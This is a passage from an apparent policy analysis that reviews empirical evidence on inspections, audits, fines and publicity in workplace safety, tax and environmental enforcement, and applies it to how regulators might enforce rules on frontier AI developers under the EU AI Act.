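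Of the firms not audited in the previous year, 41 percent had at least one violation, compared with 26 percent of those that were audited. An on-site audit lowered the violation rate in the following year by 28 percentage points, or about 70 percent, while a self-audit lowered it by 12 points, or about 30 percent.

These effects are far larger than those on workplace injuries, partly because violations are easier to reduce. A firm can correct a violation by changing suppliers or updating its records, but a factory that obeys every rule will still have accidents. The Norwegian firms had also had almost no contact with the agency, so some may simply have learned what the rules were. Telle notes that an audit can improve later compliance by making punishment for the next violation seem more likely and by teaching the firm how to comply.

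The experiment also showed that self-audits miss violations. Officials found violations at 54 percent of the firms they visited, whereas only 30 percent of self-audits revealed any. Since the agency had assigned the type of audit at random, the true rates should have been about the same. Some firms may have lied, and others may not have understood the rules. This complicates the main result, because most of the audits were self-audits and a firm may get better at filling in the form without complying any better. Adjusting for the type of the second audit hardly changed the estimate, which is reassuring but does not rule out that possibility.

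In a third part of the experiment, the agency sent letters warning randomly chosen firms that it would audit more often and could report serious violations to the police. When it later audited firms, it found violations at 41 percent of those that had received the letter and 33 percent of those that had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telle's explanation is that firms lost little by waiting for an inspector to find a problem, because the agency normally gave violators a warning and a deadline before any penalty. OSHA also sent letters to workplaces just above a lower cutoff, telling them that their injury rates were high, and Li and Singleton found no measurable improvement in safety there.

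AI regulators will depend heavily on developers' own reports. With the Norwegian design, they could cheaply learn how much those reports leave out by checking a random sample on site and comparing the results.

### How long the effect lasts

The workplace studies differ on how long the effect of an inspection lasts. In California it lasted at least five years. At the federal cutoff it seemed to vanish after one year, but the second-year estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect almost as large as the first year's. Tax data are better suited to this question because taxpayers file a return every year.

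Britain's tax authority, HMRC, randomly selected more than 53,000 people for audits of their 1998/99 to 2008/09 tax returns. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019) compared them with similar taxpayers who were eligible but not selected. Auditors reached about two-thirds of those selected and found that 36 percent of those they audited had underpaid. The average audit recovered £826 directly. Over the next five years, the average audited taxpayer also reported £1,230 more tax than they otherwise would have. In the published version of the study, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 percent of the revenue from an audit to this change in later reporting.

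The effect faded at different speeds for different kinds of income. For self-employment earnings and dividends, it was close to zero three years after its peak. For pensions, about 80 percent of it remained after six years. Advani and colleagues use this pattern to choose between three explanations. The one that fits is that an audit gives the authority accurate information about someone's income, which makes later lies easier to spot. That information stays useful for pensions, which barely change from year to year, but soon goes out of date for self-employment earnings. If audits instead made people expect larger penalties, the effect should be permanent, and if they made people expect another audit soon, it should fade at the same speed for all income.

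Only the third explanation predicts the pattern in the data. It also fits the finding that people whose returns were correct did not change their behavior after an audit. Those with errors reported more tax in later years, whether or not they had paid a penalty. The estimates for individual types of income are noisy, so Advani and colleagues also looked at people with two types of income and tested whether the less stable type returned to its old level faster. It did in eight of ten comparisons, just short of conventional statistical significance.

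*Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern in random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The audits substantially raised the tax people paid in later years, but the effect was short-lived for income that no employer, bank or other third party reported. People with volatile incomes also soon went back to their old behavior, and sophisticated taxpayers responded less.

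If inspections of AI developers work similarly, their effect should last only as long as the inspector's information about the firm stays accurate. A press in a metal-parts plant may change little in five years, but a developer may replace its main model, training methods and safety tests within one. It also employs people who are very good at understanding what an inspector can see. In both respects, it resembles the taxpayers for whom the effect of audits faded fastest.

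### Revenue per audit dollar

Counting later years raises the apparent value of an audit. In Britain, the audit itself recovered £826 of a total of about £2,060. An official who counted only the £826 would probably conclude that the authority needed fewer auditors than it does.

In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimated the return on IRS audits, including later payments. An additional $1 spent auditing taxpayers in the top tenth of the income distribution yields more than $12 in revenue, compared with $5 for taxpayers with below-median incomes. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that a face-to-face audit costs an average of $6,418 and a mail audit $564. They think tight budgets were part of the reason the IRS shifted toward mail audits.

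These ratios do not carry over to AI. Tax audits bring in revenue that a finance ministry can see in its own accounts. When a developer starts running its safety tests properly, the government collects nothing, so the ministry will see AI inspectors mainly as an expense. The comparison between income groups may be more useful, because it shows that the cases with the most at stake can justify the most spending.

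### Corporations between audits

Most of the tax evidence concerns individuals, but DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) studied corporations in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, using IRS records and financial statements. They found that after an audit, companies gradually became more aggressive about reducing their tax bills for a few years and then pulled back sharply.

DeBacker and colleagues explain this as strategy. A company that has just been audited may judge that another audit is unlikely for a while and take more risks, then grow more cautious as it expects the next one to be closer. This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because the IRS has its own reasons for auditing one company and not another. Aggressive tax planning is also not always illegal. The British data on individuals show no such dip in compliance after an audit, even among people whose returns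 had been correct.

Still, a frontier developer has more in common with these corporations than with a self-employed plumber. It has lawyers and can estimate when inspectors are likely to return. If an agency inspected on a known cycle of several years, the developer would have a safe period to cut corners after each visit. Irregular timing would remove that period without requiring more inspections, because another visit could come the next month.

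### What to expect of one visit

The table sets out the main estimates, with a dash where no comparable cost figure exists.

| Setting | Effect on those inspected | Duration | Cost per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces (Levine and colleagues) | 9.4% fewer injuries | At least 5 years | – |
| Federal OSHA lottery (Arnold Ventures) | 4% fewer injuries with days away (p = 0.07) | Average over 4 years | $3,400 |
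| Federal OSHA lottery (Johnson and colleagues) | 9% fewer serious injuries | Total over 5 years | $3,400 |
| Federal OSHA cutoff (Li and Singleton) | 20% fewer cases with days away, restricted duties or a transfer | 1 year, unclear afterwards | $6,500, average for all federal inspections |
| Norwegian importers (Telle) | Share of firms with violations 15 points lower | Measured 1 year later | – |
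| British taxpayers (Advani and colleagues) | £1,230 more tax reported, besides £826 recovered | At least 5 years, shorter for unstable income | – |
| US taxpayers (Boning and colleagues) | $5 to more than $12 in revenue per extra $1 spent | Includes later years | $564 by mail, $6,418 face to face |
| US corporations (DeBacker and colleagues) | More aggressive tax planning, then a sharp fall | A few years before the fall | – |

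One competent visit should lead a firm to correct many of the violations the inspector finds, at least for the following year. The effect on harm is smaller, probably a 4 to 9 percent reduction in serious injuries. Even that is good value at a few thousand dollars a visit. But these figures are averages over thousands of ordinary accidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a visit would prevent a single rare disaster, which is the outcome that worries many people about AI.

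When inspectors are scarce, visits alone can't reduce injuries much across a whole economy. Suppose that OSHA visits 0.5 percent of workplaces a year and that each visit cuts injuries at that workplace by 9 percent for five years. At any time, about 2.5 percent of workplaces would have had a visit in the past five years, and total injuries would be about 0.2 percent lower. If inspectors went only to workplaces with three times the average injury rate, the reduction would still be about 0.7 percent.

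AI regulators do not face that problem, since a small team could visit every frontier developer several times a year. The greater danger for them is a visit that finds nothing. The British taxpayers whose audits turned up no errors went on as before, and some of them may have been cheating in ways the auditor missed.

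## How enforcement changes firms that are not inspected

A penalty against one firm deters others only if they hear about it. Newspapers and trade publications may report the case, accountants and lawyers may tell their other clients, and managers may hear of it from competitors. A regulator can also reach firms without a case, by announcing how often it audits. These channels differ greatly in how many firms they reach and how much they change behavior.

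News of an inspection spreads most easily within a company. Using OSHA's lottery, Johnson and colleagues found that one inspection cut injuries involving days away from work by 2.2 percent at the same company's other workplaces over four years, and by 7.7 percent at those in the same region. Head offices have a reason to warn their other sites, because OSHA can classify a violation as a repeat if it cited another of the company's sites under the same rule in the previous three years. Johnson and colleagues detected no effect at other companies' workplaces, possibly because competitors seldom learn of an ordinary inspection.

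### Press releases about large fines

In 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other firms. OSHA had not told employers about the cutoff, so they had no reason to try to keep their penalties just below it. For each plant, Johnson looked at all workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, and compared those near plants with penalties above the cutoff to those near plants with penalties below it.

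The regional offices did not follow the rule strictly. According to Johnson's *Online Appendix*, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. Over the next three years, it lowered the number of violations per inspection at neighboring workplaces by 0.40. As with the inspection lottery, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of a release itself:

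0.40 / 0.24 = 1.7 fewer violations

Neighbors of plants below the cutoff had about 2.3 violations per inspection, so this is a fall of 73 percent. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. It seems implausible that reading about a fine would reduce violations more than an inspection does, and the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 percent to more than 100 percent. For workplaces within 50 kilometers, the estimated fall is 30 percent, with an interval of about 8 to 52 percent, and this is the safer figure to use.

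Johnson also calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the effect of one press release. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* gives the inputs. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers. If the release cuts violations there by 30 percent and an inspection cuts them by 48 percent, the release has the same effect as about 311 × 30/48, or 194 inspections, close to the published figure. The estimate is sensitive to the inputs. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), put it at 40 or more, while the ratio on the slides for a later talk, Johnson (2022), would give about 230.

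OSHA can't replace inspections with press releases, because each release reports the penalties from an inspection. Only about 1 percent of inspections led to penalties above the cutoff for a release. If OSHA issued a release for every one of those, and each reduced violations as much as 210 inspections, publicity would add the equivalent of about two inspections for each one OSHA carried out. That would about triple the effect of the agency's staff on violations, provided that later releases in the same town worked as well as the first.

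Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with reducing injuries in an area. Comparing neighbors on either side of the cutoff largely answers this objection, because the same things affect both groups. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but in Johnson's data it was about as large in the third year as in the first six months. His criticism that an employer with a hundred small violations may never receive a penalty large enough to make the news is harder to answer.

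Another concern is that publicity might change which workplaces OSHA inspects, since complaints and accidents trigger many visits. Johnson therefore looked separately at inspections planned in advance. Penalties fell by about 45 percent across all inspections and 43 percent in the planned ones, although the estimate for planned inspections was not quite statistically significant.

Johnson concludes that employers improve safety because workers can use bad publicity against them. Fear of inspectors does not seem to explain most of the improvement. An OSHA press release led to 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 kilometers where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where they were weak. Customers may also react to publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized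 its violations.

Publicity also brings the regulator more tips from workers. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) used the same kind of cutoff to study 554 OSHA press releases. After a release, tips from workers at nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15 percent, but the increase disappeared after about six months. The releases produced about 400 extra tips and 172 extra inspections. Tips increased mainly after releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program or received news coverage. A release can therefore raise other firms' actual chance of being caught as well as their estimate of it.

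### Fines against paper mills

Fines can have a similar effect on other firms in a much smaller industry. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills under 23 regulatory authorities, about nine per authority on average. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so violations appeared in the data whether or not an inspector came. From 1988 to 1996, the mills had 423 violations and regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

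In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 percent at mills across the state, and in the second year it was still about 27 percent lower. The first-year drop was only slightly larger, at 67 percent, for the fined mill itself. Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect on any mill. The size of a fine mattered less than whether one was issued, and the estimates imply that doubling a fine would cut violations by only about another 7 percent.

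This evidence is weaker than Johnson's because there was no lottery or cutoff, and only eight of the authorities imposed any fines. A state that began to fine mills might have tightened its permits at the same time, and the estimate would then include the effect of both changes. Fines also tend to follow bad periods, after which violations might have fallen anyway. Formal notices also followed violations, but violations did not fall noticeably after them, which is some evidence against this second explanation.

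A mill that fears a fine may start to falsify the figures it reports. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector on site and found no sign of this. Employees had a good reason to report honestly, because they risked prison for falsifying reports, while the company paid the pollution fines.

### Accountants, trading partners and announced audit rates

Tax experiments can trace how news of enforcement passes from one firm to another. Boning, Guyton and colleagues, in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, studied 12,172 US firms that an IRS algorithm had flagged as likely to fall behind on the taxes employers withhold from wages. The IRS randomly assigned each firm to a visit from a revenue officer, a letter or no contact. One quarter after a visit, the average firm paid $3,686 more than it otherwise would have. Four quarters after, it still paid $1,652 more.

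Each visited firm shared a tax preparer with an average of 23 other firms, which also began to pay more tax. The estimated increase per linked firm was $86 in the first quarter, $52 in the second, $156 in the third and $243 in the fourth. Only the fourth-quarter estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The delay makes sense if preparers mention a visit to other clients only when they next talk to them. Over the year, the linked firms together paid about 1.2 times as much extra tax as the visited firms did.

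Letters had a small direct effect that soon faded, and no measurable effect on the preparers' other clients. But the effect of letters can spread to other firms when they give firms something to discuss. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Uganda that randomly assigned tax letters to pairs of trading partners. The treated pairs corrected 23.8 percent of the discrepancies between their reports, fourteen times the rate among untreated pairs. Sellers made most of the corrections even when only the buyers had received letters, so the buyers must have told them about the letters.

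When a regulator announces its audit rates, every firm hears them directly instead of through its network. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested such announcements in Uruguay by sending letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. Some letters stated the probability of an audit and the penalty rate for evasion. Under the standard theory, firms should comply more when the stated probability is higher and less when it is surprisingly low.

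Letters about audits raised the tax that firms paid, but not in the way this theory predicts. Bergolo and colleagues think the letters frightened firms into neglecting the probability of an audit. Other taxpayers may calculate more carefully. In a Danish experiment, people responded more strongly when a letter stated a higher chance of an audit. A frontier developer, with lawyers to estimate its risks, would probably also take the probability into account, so announcing a low audit rate could reassure it.

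### The spillover arithmetic

The full effect of a case is the sum of its effects on all the firms it reaches:

total effect = effect on the inspected firm + (average effect on each other firm × number of other firms reached)

For the IRS visits, the four quarterly estimates add up to $537 for each linked firm. If the direct effect declined evenly from $3,686 to $1,652, it comes to about $10,700 over the year. The total is then

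$10,700 + ($537 × 23) = about $23,000

Each linked firm responded only 5 percent as strongly as the visited one, but there were enough of them to more than double the revenue from a visit.

For the paper mills, the spillover was strong and the group small. The average mill had about 0.22 violations a year. A 67 percent reduction at the fined mill prevents 0.145 violations in the first year, and a 64 percent reduction prevents 0.139 at each of the others. In a state with nine mills, one fine therefore prevents

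0.145 + (0.139 × 8) = about 1.26 violations

Someone who looked only at the fined mill would see about 12 percent of the fine's effect. A legislature that looked only at the penalized AI developer could make the same mistake and conclude that the regulator had achieved little for the cost of a long case.

### About ten developers

Enforcement in AI can reach only a few firms, since there are only around ten frontier developers. If a regulator penalizes one of them, the total effect is 1 + 9r times the direct effect, where r is how strongly each of the other nine responds compared with the penalized one. If the others respond as the paper mills did, r is about 0.96 and the total is 9.6 times the direct effect. If they respond as the firms linked by a tax preparer did, r is 0.05 and the total is about 1.5 times the direct effect. If they respond as employers did to ordinary OSHA inspections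 of their competitors, the total may be hardly larger than the direct effect.

Even if other firms responded as strongly as is plausible, one case could replace only about nine others, whereas Johnson calculated that one press release could replace 210 inspections. A regulator that can visit every firm also has less need of general deterrence to reach them. Deterrence could still save a lot of work, because each investigation of a large technology company may take years.

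Developers would probably respond strongly to enforcement against another developer, because they compete for the same staff and customers and their lawyers will read any decision closely. The paper mills show that a large spillover is possible in a group of about nine firms. The first case should also be the most informative, because nobody yet knows how an AI regulator will behave. In Johnson's data, violations of the rules the publicized plant had broken and violations of other rules fell by the same number. A penalty for one failure might therefore make developers more careful about other kinds of failure.

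Paper mills reported most of their violations to the regulator themselves, so a fine showed them that the regulator was willing to punish. An AI developer also has to judge whether the regulator can find a violation that the developer has hidden. A fine in a case that began with a leaked document would be little evidence of that ability. Suppose a developer thinks the regulator has a 20 percent chance of detecting and proving a violation. If a fine elsewhere raises the developer's estimate of the chance of punishment after detection from 45 to 72 percent, the overall chance of punishment rises only from 9 to 14 percent.

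It is also uncertain how workers and customers would react. Few AI developers have strong unions, and Johnson found no improvement where unions were weak. Skilled AI researchers may not need a union, since they can threaten to leave. In *Regulation by shaming* (2020), an American Economic Association interview, Johnson said that employees at companies such as Google already used social media to expose bad practices, but that the effect still needed research.

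The European Commission's first requests for information impose no penalty. If developers respond to them as the mills did to formal notices, the requests will do little to deter developers unless fines follow.

### What firms learn from inaction

Close attention from other firms can also weaken deterrence. Shimshack and Ward reason that a mill raises its estimate of the expected penalty when it sees a fine, and may lower it when the regulator leaves several violations unpunished. Among thousands of factories, few managers would notice if OSHA dropped one case, but if a frontier developer openly missed a legal deadline and the regulator did nothing, all its competitors would know.

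Early cases can change how often developers expect a new regulator to issue fines. Suppose developers think the regulator is equally likely to be strict, fining 80 percent of the violations it knows about, or lenient, fining 10 percent. Before any case, they expect it to fine 45 percent of known violations. The table shows how early cases change that expectation if developers update it by the ordinary rules of probability.

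| What developers have seen | Expected chance of a fine for a known violation |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 45% |
| One fine | 72% |
| Two fines | 79% |
| One unpunished violation | 23% |
| Two unpunished violations | 13% |
| Two unpunished violations, then one fine | 30% |

In an example with invented numbers, the first fine raises firms' expectation of punishment by 27 percentage points and the second by only 7. Two unpunished violations lower that expectation so much that a later fine still leaves it below where it started. The same pattern holds whenever firms are unsure what kind of regulator they face.

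Outsiders often cannot tell whether a regulator has left a violation unpunished because it doesn't care, lacks staff or is still building the case. During a two-year investigation, competitors may decide that the developer won't be punished and plan their next models accordingly. A regulator with few staff can reduce this risk by starting with a violation that is easy to prove, such as a missing report, and finishing the case quickly. But the effect of one fine on the paper mills had fallen by more than half in the second year, so the regulator would soon need another case.

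## Whether firms believe that penalties will be imposed

A fine written into law deters a firm only to the extent that the firm expects to pay it. That expectation depends on whether the regulator has imposed fines before, how long its cases take, whether its lawyers can defend a decision on appeal, whether it can collect the money, and whether politicians support it when a powerful firm complains.

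A low probability at any one stage can make the expected penalty small, because the probabilities multiply. Suppose, hypothetically, that a regulator fines 60 percent of the violations it proves, 70 percent of the fines survive appeal, and the regulator collects 90 percent of what remains. A firm caught breaking the rules should then expect to pay 38 percent of the statutory amount. If it pays six years late and discounts future money at 15 percent a year, the expected fine is worth about 16 percent of the statutory amount.

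### Inspections with and without penalties

Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, screened 11,947 citations on workplace safety policy and kept 43 studies. The Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research body that led the review, summarized it in *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries*. The summary reports strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and equally strong evidence that inspections without penalties do not. "Strong" refers to the number of good studies that agree. In an earlier review, the institute called evidence strong only if at least three high-quality studies had consistent findings.

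The finding about inspections without penalties is less certain. A plant that wasn't penalized may have had few violations to fix, so its injuries had little reason to fall, whatever its managers believed about the regulator. A penalized plant may have just had an unusually bad year, so its injuries might have fallen anyway. The OSHA lottery can't rule out these explanations because it randomly selected plants for inspection but not for fines.

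Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Formal notices without fines had no detectable effect on the paper mills, and warning letters did not improve compliance among Norwegian importers. None of these studies assigned penalties at random, but their weaknesses differ, so it is reasonable to conclude that inspections achieve more when violations lead to penalties.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled recent and older studies and found a 25 percent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 43 percent. The lottery studies found a reduction of 4 to 9 percent. Observational studies in the pool probably account for much of the difference. The estimate compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it cannot show how much of the effect is due to penalties.

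### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

A regulator can be lenient about a first violation and still be credible if firms know that the next one will bring a larger penalty. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gains from this approach in enforcing the Clean Air Act.

The agency gives each plant one of three statuses. A plant with no outstanding violations is in compliance. If an inspection or the plant's own report reveals a violation, the plant becomes a regular violator. Especially serious or repeated violations can make it a high-priority violator, which brings more inspections, higher fines and explicit deadlines. To leave that status, the plant must resolve every outstanding violation, including those too minor to have put it there.

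An earlier version of the study, by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018), describes a Texas refinery that became a high-priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. In 2012 it had a small release similar to earlier ones, and regulators doubled the fine because of its status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013, after it invested twice in pollution control.

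The table gives averages for 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. Some of the increase in fines may reflect worse violations, which the study's model allows for.

| Status | Chance of an inspection each quarter | Chance of a fine each quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23% | 2.8% | $610 |
| High-priority violator | 40% | 12% | $8,050 |

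Blundell and colleagues first estimated what the existing rules cost plants, so that they could predict what plants would do under different rules. They used the records to estimate the chance of an inspection, a new violation, a fine and a change of status for plants with different histories, industries and regions. In their model, a plant that is out of compliance weighs these chances every quarter and decides whether to invest in pollution control. The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained when real plants had invested. For example, if plants tend to invest once doing so would save them $400,000 in future fines, the investment probably costs them about as much as a $400,000 fine.

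On average, an investment cost a plant as much as a $480,000 fine. Spending a quarter of a year in high-priority status cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine, in addition to any actual fines, perhaps because the status harmed the plant's reputation.

In a rough calculation from these averages, discounting future costs by about 5 percent a year as the study does, a plant that stayed a high-priority violator forever would face fines and status costs with a present value of about $1.5 million, enough to justify investing. The fines for staying a regular violator forever would come to only about $48,000, which is too little to justify it. Regular violators therefore have a reason to invest mainly because they might become high-priority violators.

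Blundell and colleagues simulated enforcement without escalation. All violators in the same industry, region and risk group paid the same fine, and high-priority status added no burden of its own. With total fines held constant, pollution damage rose by 164 percent. Holding damage constant instead required 519 percent more in fines. The details below come from the 2018 version of the paper, which has slightly different estimates.

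| Simulated policy | Plants in high-priority status | Plants inspected each quarter | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.3% | 9.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Equal fines, same total fines | 30% | 20% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| Equal fines, same pollution | 2.7% | 9.8% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Fines doubled for high-priority violators | 1.0% | 9.2% | $350 | $1.47 million |

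With equal fines, a plant with many violations saves nothing by returning to regular status. Many plants for which compliance is expensive stop trying to comply, and because many more plants are in violation, each pays little. Equal fines also more than double the number of inspections, so escalation saves inspectors' time as well as reducing pollution.

The size of this effect is uncertain. If the model assumes that all plants have the same costs, it predicts that damage rises by only about 21 percent. The version with differing costs fits the data better because it accounts for some plants investing repeatedly, but its standard error implies an increase of between about 30 and nearly 300 percent. Both estimates are also predictions about rules that the plants never faced.

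Doubling fines for high-priority violators, which made escalation steeper, cut damage by less than 3 percent. An AI regulator could therefore get most of the benefit of escalating penalties from a moderate second penalty, provided that developers believed it would come. They will not believe that if the first case takes too long. A developer whose first case lasts six years could replace its models several times before it risked being treated as a repeat offender.

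### Fines imposed and fines collected in Ireland

Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, against many of the largest technology companies. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, or about 0.4 percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* shows that the problem of uncollected fines is confined to large ones. By April 2026 the regulator had collected 21 of its 35 fines, or 60 percent. But all ten fines above €17 million were under appeal, and they made up more than 99 percent of the total value. One €17 million payment from Meta accounted for about 85 percent of the money collected. Most of the others who paid were public bodies and small organizations.

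Under Irish law, a fine is not payable until a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection until the case ends. The regulator said that none of its fines was uncollectable and that many depended on a WhatsApp case at the EU's highest court, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). So far, the low collection rate is evidence of delay, and a ruling for the regulator could allow it to collect much of the money.

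The delay starts long before any appeal. In September 2026 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. The complaints went back as far as 2018 (The Irish Times, *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026), and the investigation began in 2020 (The Irish Times, *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches*, 2026). By November Google was challenging the fine in court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

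Firms may still change their behavior while fines go unpaid. Google made several changes to how it processes users' data before it was fined. Without a comparison group, these figures cannot show how much more firms would have complied if the regulator had collected the fines quickly.

Companies also go to court before a decision is final, which takes up the time of the regulator's lawyers even when the challenge fails. Meta challenged a preliminary draft decision that proposed fines of up to €430 million over a 2018 complaint, and the High Court rejected the challenge in May 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026).

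The case against TikTok moved faster. In April 2025 the regulator fined the company €530 million and ordered it to suspend transfers of user data to China unless it complied with the law within six months. In June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings and left the fine in place but told the regulator to reconsider the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*.

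The court had already paused the suspension during the appeal. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reported that the court considered the risk to consumers limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify. An AI developer ordered to withdraw a model could make the same argument about lost business. To keep the order in force during an appeal, the regulator would need convincing evidence of serious and immediate harm.

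### Faster cases and political pressure in Brussels

The European Commission has been quicker under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces directly against the largest platforms. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the platforms' duties began in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. The Commission imposed its first fine in its decision against X, almost two years after opening proceedings.

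The Commission also imposes fines on general-purpose model providers under the AI Act, so this case is a better guide to AI enforcement than the Irish ones. But it is only one case, and outsiders can partly observe X's conduct as a platform. A case about a developer's internal safety tests could take longer.

Political support is harder to assess. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in digital markets (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The US Trade Representative responded that the fine "creates uncertainty" for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

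President Trump threatened new tariffs and a possible investigation under Section 301, a US law on unfair trade practices, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*. Europeans had reason to take the threat seriously. Trump had just decided to impose duties of at least 10 percent on goods from about 60 countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026).

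The Commission had imposed the fine despite the looming tariffs, and the Irish regulator fined Google two months later. Both decisions suggest that the pressure has limits. But the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so before fining an American AI developer, it would have to consider the possible cost to European exporters, which could far exceed the fine. Outsiders rarely learn of cases that a regulator chose not to bring, so they cannot tell how much this already affects its decisions.

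Domestic politics can have a similar effect. Blundell and colleagues point out that the EPA would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Escalation helps here too, because the regulator can reserve its largest penalties for firms that have already had a chance to comply.

### Early action or continued dialogue

Shortly before the Commission's AI fining powers began in August 2026, researchers and civil-society groups sent a letter urging its leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). They argued that the system's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organizations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to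 focus on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees these models, planned to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The case for this is that a regulator learns much of what it knows about a model from the company that built it. If a company can be fined for what its engineers disclose, they may stop talking freely and the company may send every answer through its lawyers. A new regulator that doesn't yet know what good safety practice looks like would then lose a lot of useful information.

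Evidence from other fields partly supports both sides. The first few cases should change developers' expectations most, which favors acting early. But a fine within six months is unlikely, since the first one under the Digital Services Act took almost two years. Early action will therefore have to consist mostly of demanding documents, opening cases and setting deadlines.

Dialogue without consequences has worked poorly. The Norwegian importers had little reason to fix problems before an inspector came, and their self-audits missed many violations. The paper mills seem to have reported honestly despite the fines, but their employees risked prison for lying. Honest disclosure may therefore depend more on the penalty for lying than on leniency for the violations a firm admits.

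Christoph suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The Commission can ask every company that signed its voluntary code of practice to show how it is keeping its commitments, and can then discuss any problems with that company. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

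Christoph also reports that the Commission has promised more trust to companies that signed the code and more information requests to those that did not. This resembles Harrington's two groups of firms, except that a company can enter the favored group by signing the code. The arrangement would deter violations only if signatories that broke their commitments lost that trust.

On this evidence, the best policy is to punish missing or false answers from the start but be more patient about safety practices. Missing or false answers are relatively easy to prove, and punishing them protects the dialogue between the regulator and developers. When a developer discloses a weakness in its safety practices, the regulator can set a deadline for fixing it and fine the developer if it misses the deadline. Developers would then have a reason to keep talking to the regulator, and the regulator would build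 a record of using its powers.

### Litigators and case handlers

A regulator staffed mainly with engineers might find violations and still fail to punish them. TikTok appealed its fine on 11 grounds, including unfair procedure, errors of assessment, errors of law and mistakes in applying the rules on fines, according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision*. Engineers can help answer a claim that the regulator misjudged the facts, but most of the other arguments are about law or how officials ran the case.

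Case handlers request documents, track deadlines, keep records of the evidence, make sure the company can respond to it, and draft the decision. A mistake at any of these stages can give the company grounds for appeal years later, so litigators should join early enough to catch it. Engineers need to stay available after the investigation because a court may ask how dangerous a model is before it lets an order take effect.

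Long cases also make early staffing needs misleading. Once a regulator has been operating for longer than a typical case lasts,

lawyers needed = new cases per year × years per case × lawyers per case

Suppose an agency opens two cases a year. Each takes two years to investigate and three to litigate, and needs three lawyers throughout. The agency needs six lawyers in its first year, but by its fifth it has ten cases open and needs 30. If it still has only six, it will have to drop cases, settle them for less or stop opening new ones.

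## What inspectors are able to find

A regulator's lawyers can defend only the cases its inspectors have built. Hiring more inspectors allows more visits, but the chance of detecting a violation also depends on where inspectors go and what they can learn there.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

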